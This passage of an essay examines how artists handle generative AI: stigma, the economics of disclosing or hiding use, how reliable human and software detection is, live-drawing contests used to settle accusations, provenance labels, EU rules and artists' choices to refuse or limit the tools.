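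Artists are clearly not the only people who worry about what colleagues think of their using AI. Claude also interviewed 1,000 people from other occupations, and 69% of them mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work, close to the 70% above. One fact-checker "just said nothing" when a colleague said they hated AI. The two percentages come from slightly different themes, and stigma in an office may be much milder than in an illustrators' forum, where other members may refuse to work with someone who uses AI.

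Some of the creative professionals shared their critics' concerns. A creative director who no longer hired a product photographer at $2,000 a day said, "I fully understand that my gain is another creative's loss."

### Admitting, hiding and proving

The penalty for using AI and the premium for human-made work depend on what buyers know. Artists who say they use AI face the penalty, while those who don't disclose it avoid the penalty unless someone finds out. Artists who refuse to use AI get the premium only if buyers believe them. In the tests before Horton's experiments, viewers thought most of the unlabelled pictures were human-made, so artists who don't disclose their AI use may even get part of the premium.

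A simple model, with invented prices, shows how these choices affect one another. Suppose buyers pay $100 for a print they know the artist painted by hand, $80 if the artist admits to using AI, and $60 if someone exposes an artist who hid it. When buyers don't know how a print was made, they pay an average weighted by the share of such prints they think are made with AI. If they think half are, they pay (100 + 80) ÷ 2 = $90.

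An artist who keeps quiet about using AI then gets $90, or $60 if exposed, while one who admits it gets $80. Keeping quiet pays better on average when the chance of exposure is below one in three, since 90 − 30 × ⅓ = 80.

| | Buyers think half of unlabelled prints are generated | Buyers think four-fifths are | Half are, and buyers pay only $70 for admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven hand-painted | $100 | $100 | $100 |
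| No information | $90 | $84 | $85 |
| Admitted AI use | $80 | $80 | $70 |
| Exposed AI use | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Chance of exposure above which admitting pays better | 33% | 17% | 60% |

In the first case, an artist who refuses AI but can't prove it gets $90 for her print, $10 less than she would get if there were no silent users. She loses more as buyers grow more suspicious, and at four-fifths she gets only $4 more than an artist who openly uses AI. She has then given up the time the tool would have saved and gained almost nothing from buyers. Proof becomes more valuable to her, and users lose less by admitting they use AI because staying silent no longer earns them much.

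When buyers penalize artists more harshly for admitting they use AI, more of those artists have reason to hide it, because admitting it becomes almost as damaging as being caught. How often artists get caught determines whether stricter attitudes deter AI use or only lead more artists to hide it.

Some of the price experiments suggest that buyers don't care how the artist made the picture. If so, every price in the table is about the same. Artists could then admit to using AI without losing sales, but those who refuse to use it couldn't charge more. The penalty for using AI would come mostly from colleagues and from clients who judge the person, and an artist who sells to strangers could largely ignore it.

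On a platform, the same AI-generated content can get very different engagement depending on whether its creator admits to using AI, the platform detects it or nobody finds out, according to *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026). How much an artist discloses may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, readers' trust fell when a detailed note explained how the writer had used AI, but not when a single line mentioned it. About two-thirds of the readers still preferred detailed notes. An illustrator who gives her audience the full account it asks for could therefore lose more trust than one who uses a vague label such as "made with some AI assistance".

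### Whether peers should punish it

Artists who condemn colleagues for using AI can argue that they are defending a rule no one can sustain alone, because each illustrator gains by generating her drafts even if most lose when everyone does. Laws and contracts rarely prevent this, so artists have to make the rule unpleasant to break, as unions have long done with strikebreakers. Censure also reassures artists who refuse to use AI that others are giving up its benefits too, and it sometimes leads to formal rules, such as marketplace bans.

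Whether it is fair to condemn artists who use AI depends partly on the reason for objecting. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill separates faults that mainly concern a person's own life from conduct that injures others. He thinks we may avoid someone's company over the first, without parading the fact, but that the second can deserve open moral condemnation. On Mill's view, an artist who objects to generated pictures because they are lazy or ugly has a reason not to collaborate with the people who make them, but little reason to denounce those people. An artist who believes that users take part in a wrong against other artists can justify saying so in public. Angry posts about AI art often mix the two objections.

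The case against censuring artists who use AI is that the criticism falls on the wrong people. A junior artist who generated images on a studio's orders has a portfolio page where strangers can leave comments, while the studio that replaced its concept artists has no such page and has lawyers to protect it. Ain Moses, the Malaysian illustrator whose employer had her writing prompts, would have been an easy target if she had posted that work without explaining it, as would an illustrator who uses AI because she has lost much of the use of her hands.

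Some evidence also suggests that people judge some AI users more harshly than others. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, report that reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers they believed had used AI 9% less competent on average, and that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Nobody has shown that artists judge one another this way, but an art forum has fewer safeguards against such bias than a company's code review.

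Defenders of censure can reply that nearly everyone can claim financial need. Ines's invented rival would say, correctly, that he can't afford to stop at the lower fee. But if every hard-pressed artist gets an exemption, the rule will bind only those rich enough not to need one. Unions faced the same problem, because strikebreakers were often poorer than strikers, and one of their responses was to set up strike funds. Artists who expect colleagues to turn down work have a similar reason to help them, for example by passing commissions to them.

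Critics can also hold artists accountable without shaming them publicly. In *Enforcing Social Norms* (2020), the philosophers Paul Billingham and Tom Parr argue that public shaming can be justified but very often isn't, because it must be proportionate and necessary and leave the person a way back. Online pile-ons seldom meet these conditions. No one in them decides how much punishment is enough, and a thousand people who each write one mild insult can end a career. A critic can instead send a private message asking how an artist made a picture, which takes a minute and may reveal that an employer required the use of AI.

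The artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* refuse to use generative AI themselves, but much of their criticism of others depended on how those people used it. They often distinguished people who use AI to make money from those who use it for themselves, and one aimed the harshest words, "a violence against those artists", at employers who replace staff. They also wanted people to disclose their use of AI. One thought that an artist who hadn't done all the work "should probably mention" having used it.

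Asking artists to disclose AI use makes sense only if they are treated better for admitting it than for hiding it. If a forum expels an illustrator for mentioning a generated reference image, and would have done no more had it caught her lying about it, other illustrators have a reason to say nothing. Peers can object to her use of AI and still treat her better than someone who lied to a buyer. A buyer who was lied to has a complaint against the artist regardless of how companies trained the model.

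## Accusations and proof that work is human-made

Ines can write on her website that she paints every cover by hand, but a rival who generates his covers with AI can make the same claim. A buyer who would pay extra for covers made without AI has to judge the pictures or ask for some kind of proof to tell the two artists apart.

### How well people and software can tell

Most people do only a little better than guessing at telling AI images from human-made ones. In the Astral Codex Ten test that Chen and colleagues analysed, even self-described art experts scored 66.9%, and the median for everyone was 60%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an average of 54% among 165 people who tried to tell real pictures from Midjourney's, though Pavão chose difficult images on purpose. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated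 portraits* (2026), people were right about 85% of the time, and the newest AI models did better. Faces may be easier to judge than other subjects. The portrait test also used older generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and OpenAI has replaced its model several times since.

Professional artists are better than the public at recognizing AI images, but they still often mistake human work for AI. *Organic or Diffused*, a 2024 study, showed people 20 pictures each and asked which ones AI had made. The 177 members of the public were right 59% of the time, the 3,803 professional artists 75%, and the 13 well-known experts 83%. For artists who don't use AI, the important number is the false positive rate, the share of human-made pictures mistaken for AI. It was 23.5% for the professionals and 20.8% for the experts. When told about their mistakes, several experts explained that they had seen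 real inconsistencies. In one picture of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch didn't quite line up with the latch because the human painter had made a mistake.

Detection software varies even more. In the same study, the commercial detector Hive flagged none of the 280 human works and caught about 97% of the AI ones, while a competitor, Illuminarty, flagged 67% of the human works. Detectors also go out of date. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on pictures from older image generators and then tested them on 10,000 pictures from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The best detector made errors on 0.3% of pictures from the familiar generators but missed 43% of the new ones, and the worst missed 58%.

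Those detectors rarely misclassified human work as AI-generated, with false positive rates from 0.2% to 8.2%. But the human works in the test belonged to styles such as Baroque, Impressionism and ukiyo-e (Japanese woodblock prints). False positives may well be more common for present-day illustrators of glossy fantasy portraits, whose work looks much more like typical AI output.

Writers face the same problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several AI detectors on academic texts written before ChatGPT existed. Some detectors flagged under 1% of the texts, and others flagged nearly all of them. Detectors that measure how predictable the words are often misclassified prose by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

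### What a flag is worth

An AI detector that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about a large share of the works it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 works on a site are AI-made, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the human-made ones. It flags 18 AI-made works and 8 human-made ones, so about 31% of the flagged works (8 of 26) are human-made.

The next table repeats the calculation with error rates from the two studies of art. It still assumes that 20 works in 100 are AI-made, and a different share would change the last column.

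| Checker | AI works flagged (of 20) | Human works flagged (of 80) | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Members of the public, 2024 | 11.9 | 32.6 | 73% |
| Professional artists, 2024 | 14.9 | 18.8 | 56% |
| Expert artists, 2024 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 49% |
| Best of five detectors on a new generator, 2026 | 11.4 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Worst of the five on a new generator, 2026 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 44% |

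On these figures, a professional artist who calls a picture AI-generated is wrong more often than right. The best detector rarely flags human-made work as AI, but it misses almost half of the AI works, so a client can't assume that a person made a picture just because the detector didn't flag it.

The share of flagged artists who are innocent depends heavily on how many of the works are AI-made. If only 5 works in 100 are AI-made, the checker in the invented example flags 4.5 of them and 9.5 human works, so 68% of the artists it flags are innocent. If half are AI-made, that share falls to 10%. An accusation is therefore most likely to be false on a forum that has kept AI out, although its members may be the most eager to make one.

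Accusers don't check pictures at random, and one who already has a reason for suspicion, such as an artist suddenly delivering ten times as many pictures, starts from a higher probability than 20%. A second opinion can also help. If two checkers with the invented error rates make their mistakes independently and both must agree, they flag 16.2 AI works and 0.8 human ones, so under 5% of the accused are innocent. But two people who noticed the same flaw, such as a crooked latch, haven't formed independent opinions, and neither have 200 commenters under one post. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) argues that groups may succeed where individuals fail, based on a study of a Reddit forum where members work out together whether something is real.

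Small error rates also add up over a career. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-made pictures, and its mistakes are independent, an illustrator who posts 100 pictures has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.2%, the chance is still about 18%.

### Artists who faced suspicion

In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with more than 20 million members, banned the Vietnamese digital artist Ben Moran over a fantasy scene they took for AI work. Moran had painted it as a commission for a book cover and offered to show the layered working file. A moderator replied that it made no difference, because the picture looked so much like AI that nobody would believe Moran, and that Moran should find a different style.

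That reply falsely accused Moran of using AI, which the file could have disproved. It also accused Moran of painting in a style that AI can now imitate, and no evidence could refute that. An artist in that position can change style or live with the suspicion. This is even more unfair because image models may have learned such styles from the work of artists like Moran.

The American musician Benn Jordan describes milder but constant accusations. In *Not Everything is AI Art* (October 2026), he wrote that for a couple of years every one of his YouTube videos had drawn comments shaming him for AI artwork, some personally disappointed and others angry. Jordan's main trade is music, so these comments are presumably more an annoyance than a threat to his income. An illustrator who received the same comments under every picture would have to worry about publishers reading them.

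Artists can also be blamed for pictures they did not make. May (2026) reports in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' signatures on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. One cartoon, which showed Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, carried Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" signature. Readers who disliked it would have had good reason to blame Loper, and those who realised it was AI-generated might have concluded that he used AI.

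### Drawing under observation

The most developed response to such accusations is the AI *duidu*, a bet that settles the dispute by having the accused artist draw live. Shen and colleagues studied its use in a Chinese commission community where clients pay for anime-style pictures of characters, often ones they have invented. The researchers interviewed 17 women aged 18 to 32, whom they found through posts about such contests. Eleven had been accusers, five had been intermediaries, and only three had been accused (two had held two roles).

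A dispute starts when someone notices a suspicious picture, often in a social media feed. The clues include warped eyelashes, extra fingers and ornaments that break off in the middle. One accuser pointed to a braided chain that stopped where it met a string of beads. Sometimes a commission platform flags the work first, and one artist learned of the suspicion from a risk warning on her shop page. Most people who have doubts keep quiet, partly for fear of the artist's fans. When somebody does ask, a reply that is rude or seems to stall often turns the question into a challenge.

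The accused artist proposes the contest surprisingly often. Whoever proposes it, both sides find it hard to back out. An accuser who won't bet looks like a slanderer, and an artist who refuses looks guilty, although one accuser admitted that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists".

The accuser and the artist negotiate the rules of each live-streamed contest and usually put up two or three times the artist's normal price, which an intermediary holds. The first contests involved no money, but stakes were added later to discourage artists from disappearing and to compensate those wrongly accused. The accuser typically sets a subject that resembles the disputed picture and reveals it only once the stream has begun, "leaving no time at all to use AI", as one participant put it. A camera may film the artist's hands and desk as well as the screen, and one set of rules limited bathroom breaks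 to five minutes. Contests now normally last two hours, though some early ones ran overnight.

Afterwards, artists and experienced clients vote on whether AI was used to make the original picture. Voters may first have to show payment records or a platform's certification. They compare line quality, drafting habits, the handling of faces and hair, and the time the artist spent on difficult details. In one contest 157 of 202 voters decided against the artist, and in another 252 of 287 did.

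The interviewees' own contests ended as follows, with some possibly counted twice because more than one participant described them:

| Outcome | Contests |
|---|---|
| Accuser won | 10 |
| Cancelled | 8 |
| Still in progress | 2 |
| Artist won | 0 |

One accuser guessed that artists had cleared themselves "maybe ten or twenty" times in all. An intermediary said the number was low because nobody challenges artists whose work has no visible problems. That may be right, but the record would look much the same if the test were biased against the accused. Nobody knows whether the disputed pictures were human-made, so the votes can't show how often the voters are right.

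The live-streamed drawing contest tests whether the artist can draw as well as the disputed picture suggests. It catches beginners who pass off AI images as their own, but it can't catch a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because she can draw the picture anyway. An honest artist who draws badly under pressure can also fail. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, while viewers mocked her, and found the result "somewhat unsatisfactory". Some artists avoid ordinary corrections during the stream because erasing a line might look suspicious. Outsiders who don't know the customs are at a further disadvantage. One believed that finishing a drawing live would be enough to win, and learned only after losing that the voters had other criteria.

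Many contests never reach a vote. Accused artists withdraw most often, and the community tends to treat this as a confession, while an accuser who withdraws is only considered to have lost. But withdrawal can have other causes. One artist pulled out after the accuser looked up the cost of notarising the agreement, and one intermediary ran off with the money. Some losers have also refused to accept the result or pay.

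Participants agreed that losing money matters much less than losing a reputation. Artists who lose a dispute face blacklists, public warnings and fewer commissions, and sometimes lose their platform certification after a wave of reports. Some refund clients or delete their accounts. One accused artist, whose contest was cancelled, reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case. "People announce who won, but few ever speak of the psychological problems," she told the researchers. The penalties fall unevenly because a dishonest artist can open a new account under another name, while an artist with ten years of work under her own name has far more to lose by doing that.

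Most of the interviewees still defended the practice, mainly as a deterrent. They had a point that the alternatives were weak, since the platforms reviewed only a finished picture and a few process images. But a deterrent that relies on fear needs some way to restore the standing of people who are wrongly accused, and Shen and colleagues found few.

### What an artist can show

A proof is useful to Ines if faking it would take an AI user much more effort than supplying it takes her. By that standard, most available proofs have been getting worse.

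Recordings of the creative process used to be among the best proof that a person made a work. Drawing apps such as Procreate can save a time-lapse of every stroke, so a digital painter gets a recording with almost no extra work, while an oil painter has to film her easel, possibly for 80 hours. Yet members of the Chinese art community no longer trust such recordings much, because AI can fake a drawing process too. Even genuine recordings can add to suspicion. One accused artist posted a video that showed a draft with hardly any changes, and viewers took the lack of hesitation as further evidence of AI use. A recording also doesn't show whether the artist is copying a generated picture from a second monitor.

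Layered files, which keep the sketch, flat colours and shading separate, have lost credibility as proof because software can now split a finished picture into layers. Carelessly faked files still have gaps. One interviewee described a layer file in which a highly polished element had nothing underneath it. Honest artists who paint everything on one layer have no such file to offer, and those who have one may not want to send a stranger online an editable copy of a client's unpublished cover.

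Some artists use the picture itself to show that a person made it. Dean (2026), in *AI art is making artists embrace something digital art spent years avoiding*, reports that digital artists are bringing back the flaws they used to remove. A flaw is weak evidence, because a user can ask a generator for visible brushwork or a wobbly line. It is also risky, because viewers may mistake it for a generator's error. Artists can also protect themselves by keeping a steady style, since a sudden change attracts suspicion, but those who want to experiment may then decide to wait.

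Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. When an artist exports a picture, the software attaches a record of the steps taken, such as opening a photograph, cropping it and using a generative tool. The software signs the record cryptographically and includes a digital fingerprint of the picture. If anybody later alters either one, the two no longer match, and a viewer can check this with free software.

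The signature on an image's credentials shows that a particular program made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete. If someone takes a screenshot of a generated image and opens it in a painting program, the original credentials are lost, and the program can truthfully record only that he imported an unlabelled picture. Credentials are therefore better at revealing AI use by people who don't hide it than at proving that nobody used AI. They can also disappear when a website compresses an upload. Thakur and colleagues cite missing and unreliable provenance tags on reposted images as a reason to keep working on detectors. An artist who refuses Adobe's software on principle may have no credentials at all, and a suspicious client might hold that against her.

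Marks that say "human-made" depend mostly on the artist's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced its Human Authored mark in January 2025. A writer registers a book, signs an agreement that a human wrote the text, and gets a listing in a public database. The agreement allows minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking. The Guild doesn't examine manuscripts, but it owns the trademark, so it can act against a writer who lied. Not By AI, which offers badges for websites, art and other work, asks users to display one only if they estimate that people made at least 90% of the content. Nobody checks the estimate, and it isn't obvious how to calculate it. Ines's two centimetres of generated sky cover about 9% of a front cover, so she could narrowly qualify for the badge.

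A promise backed by penalties is more credible than a bare claim, since a writer who lies to the Guild has more to lose than one who lies on a website. But the penalties apply only if someone detects the lie. Like organic food schemes, which inspect farms, a stricter certification scheme would require inspectors to check sketches, files and studios, and this would cost money. In the invented print market described earlier, proof raised the price of a hand-painted print from $90 to $100. A $50 inspection would pay for itself on an edition of more than five prints but not on a single print, so small sellers would be the least able to prove their work is human-made.

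### What the law makes people label

The European Union's AI Act requires AI content to be identified, rather than human-made work. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU introduces world’s first AI law* (Tridwip, 2026) reports that companies that provide generators must add machine-readable marks to their output, and that organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December 2026. The dates probably differ because an amendment gave companies whose generators were already on the market in August until December to add the marks.

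Neither duty covers every generated picture that an artist might sell. The visible disclosure duty concerns "content that looks authentic but is not", according to *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026). It would cover a generated photograph of a real politician at a real castle, but almost certainly not a generated painterly picture of a fox in a wood on a novel's cover, because nobody would take that for a record of an event. Even for deepfakes, the Act requires only a discreet disclosure when the work is evidently artistic or fictional.

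The machine-readable marks apply more widely, since they cover the fox as well. They could eventually help Ines if nearly every generator marked its pictures and the marks survived editing. A client could then scan a cover, find no mark, and have some reason to believe her. But people who run free models at home can remove the marking step, and others can try to damage the mark. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, but members of its commission community still told Shen and colleagues that no official tool could settle a dispute.

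Rules that require labels on AI pictures don't require anyone to certify that a picture is human-made, so an unlabelled picture might come from a painter or from a generator that doesn't label its output. If buyers assume that every AI picture is labelled, they may trust unlabelled AI pictures more than they did before the rules.

### Human washing

All these proofs concern how somebody made a picture, but a person can paint a picture whose idea came from AI. TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* reported on 4 December 2026 that some people generate an image, a piece of music or a design with AI and then pay a professional to remake it. Some are already happy with the AI's version but want a person to have been involved in making it. The company Art & See turns customers' generated images into physical art. The article connects this to "human washing",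 its term for brands that profit from the growing appeal of human craft and sometimes disguise their own use of AI.

If a customer sends a painter a generated landscape to work from and hangs the painting at home, the painter misleads nobody, because the customer knows where the composition came from. The same is true of illustrators who redraw generated pictures for clients.

Selling the painting as "human-made" creates a problem, because every proof described so far would support the claim. The painter could film each brushstroke, show her preparatory sketches, pass a live drawing test and sign the canvas. A detector would be checking a photograph of real paint. None of this would show where the composition came from, which is a large part of what many buyers thought they were paying for.

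The older trade in painted reproductions describes its work more accurately. Painters in Dafen, a district of Shenzhen in southern China, have copied famous works in oil by hand for decades, and sellers advertise the copies as hand-painted reproductions. No one who buys a Dafen *Sunflowers* thinks that the painter invented it. An equally accurate description of the landscape, or of Ines's copied fox, would mention the generated image. "Hand-painted" alone is true, but it leads buyers to assume that the painter also invented the image.

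Brands have more to gain from showing only part of the process. Suppose a coffee company uses AI to generate fifty poster designs, chooses one, and hires a muralist to paint it on a wall while a film crew records her. The film is genuine and the company never says that she designed the mural, but viewers conclude that she did. The company paid her for several days' work and avoided paying a designer. An artist who cares about colleagues' jobs would object to the lost design work even if the company disclosed the whole process, while one who cares about honesty might be satisfied by a brief disclosure at the end of the film.

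People can also doubt the label "human-made" when it is true. Moran's fantasy scene was entirely human-made, but the moderators rejected it because of how it looked. A mural designed by a generator would probably pass the same inspection, since people could see someone painting it. Ines would do better to make a narrower claim that a client could partly check, such as that she composed and painted the cover herself from her own sketches and used no generated picture as a reference. The client would still have to take her word about the reference.

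## What artists do: refusing, setting limits, hiding use and leaving

Estimates of how many professionals use generative tools vary widely. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026), a sponsored article, describes a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, a Shutterstock company that sells stock assets and AI tools. The survey found that 87% used AI at work at least occasionally and 58% used it every day. Other companies report similarly high use. Adobe (2026) reports that 1% of creative professionals use no AI, and Adler reports that 94% of 3,000 content creators surveyed for the music-licensing company Epidemic Sound used it. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, however, 85% of visual artists never used generative AI in their work.

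Differences in recruitment probably explain most of the gap. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through artists' social networks, and people with grievances had the most reason to respond. Software companies have the opposite problem. Hichame Assi, the president of Shutterstock, told May that in Envato's community "creatives were quietly working AI into client jobs". If Envato mainly asked its customers, it missed illustrators who cancelled their subscriptions when the AI tools arrived.

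The mix of occupations explains only part of the difference between the Adobe and Carnegie Mellon survey results. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) covers nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan. About 34% of its illustrators and artists used AI daily, compared with 41% of its graphic designers, and 25% were sceptical or opposed, compared with 13%. Illustrators were more cautious, but their results alone were still very different from Carnegie Mellon's.

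Researchers also disagree about who is a creative and what counts as use. For another survey that year, Adobe (2026) defined creators as people who publish digital content several times a month and earn money from it, which could include someone who films product reviews. It left out full-time employees in traditional creative jobs, such as concept artists at game studios. Envato's measure of AI use at work would include an illustrator who asks a chatbot to tidy up an invoice, even if she has never generated a picture. Such a broad definition of use probably inflates the company figures, but it makes little difference in Jiang's survey, where 88% of respondents had never used image generators, only three points more than had never used generative AI of any kind.

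There is no list of all professional artists to sample from, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole group. The survey of American arts graduates, 52% of whom used generative AI professionally, may come closest, because its organisers didn't rely on AI customers or critics to find respondents.

Daily use of AI tools rose from 49% to 58% between Envato's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and active avoidance rose from 3% to 8%. Creative Bloq's *Gen Z is all-in on AI art* reports that the earlier survey covered more than 1,700 people, so the rise in avoidance is too large to be chance, though Envato may have reached somewhat different people the second time. If the change is real, fewer people now use the tools only occasionally, because some have started using them daily and others have given them up.

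Many of those in between object to the tools and use them anyway. Adobe sorted its June respondents into four groups by attitude and calls the largest (41%) the "pragmatic middle". Most people in this group use AI at least weekly, and 86% say it has been good for their work. But 92% think that companies shouldn't train AI on artists' work without consent, so at least 78% must hold both views (86 + 92 − 100). Some of them may use licensed models and see no conflict. Adobe, which sells AI tools, describes the group as "still reachable". Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), which covers 882 professionals, similarly describes an industry "using AI tools it doesn't trust".

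Uppbeat (2026) has the opposite commercial interest, since it sells music and other assets made by people. It surveyed 1,792 creators in February and March 2026, and three times as many felt negative as positive about AI in other people's work. Of those who felt negative, 46% used AI tools themselves. A filmmaker can, without hypocrisy, use AI to remove hiss from a recording and dislike a rival's wholly generated videos.

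### Refusing

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* gives the fullest account of why artists refuse generative AI, based on interviews with 15 queer artists between March and May 2024. Eight had never used it, six used it rarely and one sometimes. An illustrator called her refusal "deliberate", because the companies had built the models from people's work without their consent. A fan fiction writer who had once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical concept felt guilty afterwards and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values".

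The interviews explain why people refuse, but they are poor evidence of whether a professional can afford to, because only one of the 15 interviewees lived mainly from art. Adobe's survey hints that experience makes refusing easier. Nearly half of its "deliberate skeptics", the 10% of respondents who rarely use AI, have worked for more than ten years, and people that established are more likely to have clients who will accept a refusal.

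Refusing also takes continual work. One designer in Jiang's survey hadn't updated Photoshop "in ages" and kept having to turn off new features. An illustrator gave up Adobe's programs altogether for fear that a client's work would end up in training data. One of the queer artists, who makes ceramics, prints and clothes, has stopped posting art online and shows it only in person. That protects new work, but not the pictures on a Tumblr blog that the artist may have forgotten about since 2013. Someone who gives pots to friends would have a smaller audience after leaving the internet, while Ines would lose the portfolio through which publishers find her.

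Artists who refuse to use generative AI keep the commitment in their own conduct, but part of the burden can fall on other people. If a studio artist won't generate backgrounds, the manager may give the job to a junior colleague who feels less able to say no. When a freelancer loses income by refusing, their family has less to live on too.

### Setting limits

Many artists allow generative tools for some tasks and rule them out for others. In the survey for *The Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* (Beeson, 2026), 59.4% of respondents accepted AI for technical help such as removing noise and adding captions, and 56.5% for ideas and research. Only 20.2% accepted it for generating music, sounds or other assets, and 6.7% accepted fully generated work. The respondents included YouTubers, podcasters and hobbyists, so the exact figures may not fit illustrators, though the same order of acceptance seems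 plausible for them.

In *Generative AI in the creative sector*, a New Zealand interview study, people used generative AI most often for routine administration, much of it work nobody would have paid them to do. Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* describes musicians who let AI schedule promotions and draft emails but write and sing their own songs. This limit is compatible with solidarity, because few musicians would have hired someone to write the emails, but it doesn't address consent if the email program was trained on other people's writing without their permission.

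But artists don't always keep AI out of the most creative part of their work. Adobe asked professionals which of their tasks need a great deal of creativity and which they use AI for.

| Task | Needs a great deal of creativity | Use AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Preparing final files | 31.2% | 73.5% |
| Researching references and styles | 29.5% | 85.8% |
| Reviewing work with clients or colleagues | 26.9% | 56.4% |
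| Revising after feedback | 23.9% | 66.8% |
| Organising files | 17.7% | 65.0% |

Adobe's report concludes that artists resist AI least in the tasks furthest from creative authorship, such as managing files, but its figures suggest nearly the reverse. Perhaps artists feel safe using AI for ideas because it leaves no visible trace, so an illustrator who generates twenty compositions and paints one can still say that every brushstroke is hers. Clients may see it differently. In a study of freelancers and clients that I return to below under disclosure, all the clients treated generating ideas as a major use of AI, while many of the freelancers considered it minor.

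The best evidence on how artists' limits on AI use change over time comes from a study of Chinese digital painters, which *Where Does the Human End?* and *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* both describe. The researchers asked 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, the same questions in interviews every year from 2021 to 2025. They therefore recorded what each painter thought in 2022, rather than what the painter remembered three years later.

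One illustrator, 24 when the study began, said in 2022 that if AI could borrow from her drawings without asking, it was stealing her future opportunities. By 2024 she was generating backgrounds with AI and found it "extremely convenient". A year later she was producing three or four concept drawings a day, at a company where one a week had once counted as fast. Her income had barely changed, and clients asked for more revisions because she was quick. Only one in four of Envato's respondents reported any financial gain from AI.

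Another painter said in 2022 that his colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat and that he felt out of touch if he ignored them. In 2024 he told the researchers, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice." He needed ten days for a drawing that AI finished in a minute, but he still thought his own looked better.

Two women set more definite limits. One, a professional, began in 2023 by collecting AI-generated characters for their colours. By 2025 she was using AI for backgrounds and rough layouts, but never for a character's face. If AI designed the face, she said, she would feel she was "approving someone else's work instead of drawing". The other, a hobbyist, sketched by hand, used AI for the base colours, then corrected what looked wrong and finished the details herself.

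These limits protect the painter's sense that the picture is hers, but the people whose pictures trained the model are no better off if she paints the face herself. The painters worried about copyright throughout the five years, but by 2025 much of that worry had shifted to how much of a picture an artist must make to call it her own. An artist who sets limits this way may keep her commitment to craft but, without noticing, leave her commitment to other artists out of the rule.

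### Training a model on one's own work

An artist who objects only to AI models being trained on art without consent could supply the training pictures herself. In 2018 the British artist Anna Ridler took about 10,000 photographs of tulips, labelled them by hand and trained an image model on them. The Canadian singer Grimes did something similar with her voice in 2023. She released software that turns other people's singing into an imitation of hers, and offered to split the royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song with it.

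Ridler's method works for a model that makes only tulips. LAION's collection was nearly 600,000 times the size of hers, and an illustrator with a few hundred paintings can't train a general image generator from scratch. She can fine-tune an existing one on her paintings, but its ability to draw a fox or a wood will come from other people's pictures. Her consent covers only the last and smallest part of the training. She comes closer to keeping her rule if the underlying model was trained on licensed pictures.

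The queer artists had mixed feelings about models trained with consent. One, who makes fan art, compared using them to drawing over a "base", a template posted for others to use, and compared training without consent to tracing someone's picture. Another thought consent would make the tools "a lot more ethical" but worried that people would use them to make pictures the contributors would hate.

A model of Ines's own style would also not address her rivals' complaint about lost work. If she worked for a studio, the model could harm her too, because the studio might keep it after she left.

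### Keeping quiet

More than half of the AI users in Envato's survey had used AI on key client work without telling the client. Since 87% of respondents used AI, that is over four in ten of all respondents. The downside of hiding it is mostly the risk of being found out.

Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, studied why freelancers in many trades don't tell clients they use AI. They interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Of those interviewed, 16 told clients about AI only if asked, three never told them, and five always told them at the start. The rest decided case by case or admitted it with reassurances, for example that AI had only helped with proofreading.

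| | Freelancers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers don't need to disclose AI use | 53.8% | 40.7% |
| Freelancers would or should disclose it unprompted | 8.6% | 25.9% |
| The client allows AI | 65.6% | 78.1% |

Most of the interviewed freelancers thought bringing up AI would be awkward, like telling a boss which program they use for email, but they weren't afraid of the client's reaction. Illustrators have more reason to be afraid, because peers and art directors can treat AI users harshly. The last row suggests that some freelancers hide AI use their clients would have allowed, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

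Freelancers often justified not disclosing their AI use by assuming that clients could tell. About 63.5% believed that clients could recognise AI work most of the time, and one took a client not mentioning it as a "silent 'yes'". Clients were much less confident, rating their ability to spot it at 3.11 out of 5. A client who can't tell that AI was used hasn't agreed to it by saying nothing, especially if that client is a publisher who commissioned a hand-painted cover.

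Banning AI can discourage freelancers from disclosing that they use it. When Hwang and colleagues showed 100 other freelancers real client policies, many saw a ban as a reason not to disclose AI use, since doing so would only confirm that they had broken the rule. They were more willing to disclose under policies that encouraged AI. An illustrator who secretly uses AI on a job that forbids it breaks her commitment to honesty and puts the client at risk, perhaps of not owning the copyright it thinks it has. She also makes buyers more suspicious of unlabelled work, including work by artists who refuse AI.

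### Glaze and Nightshade

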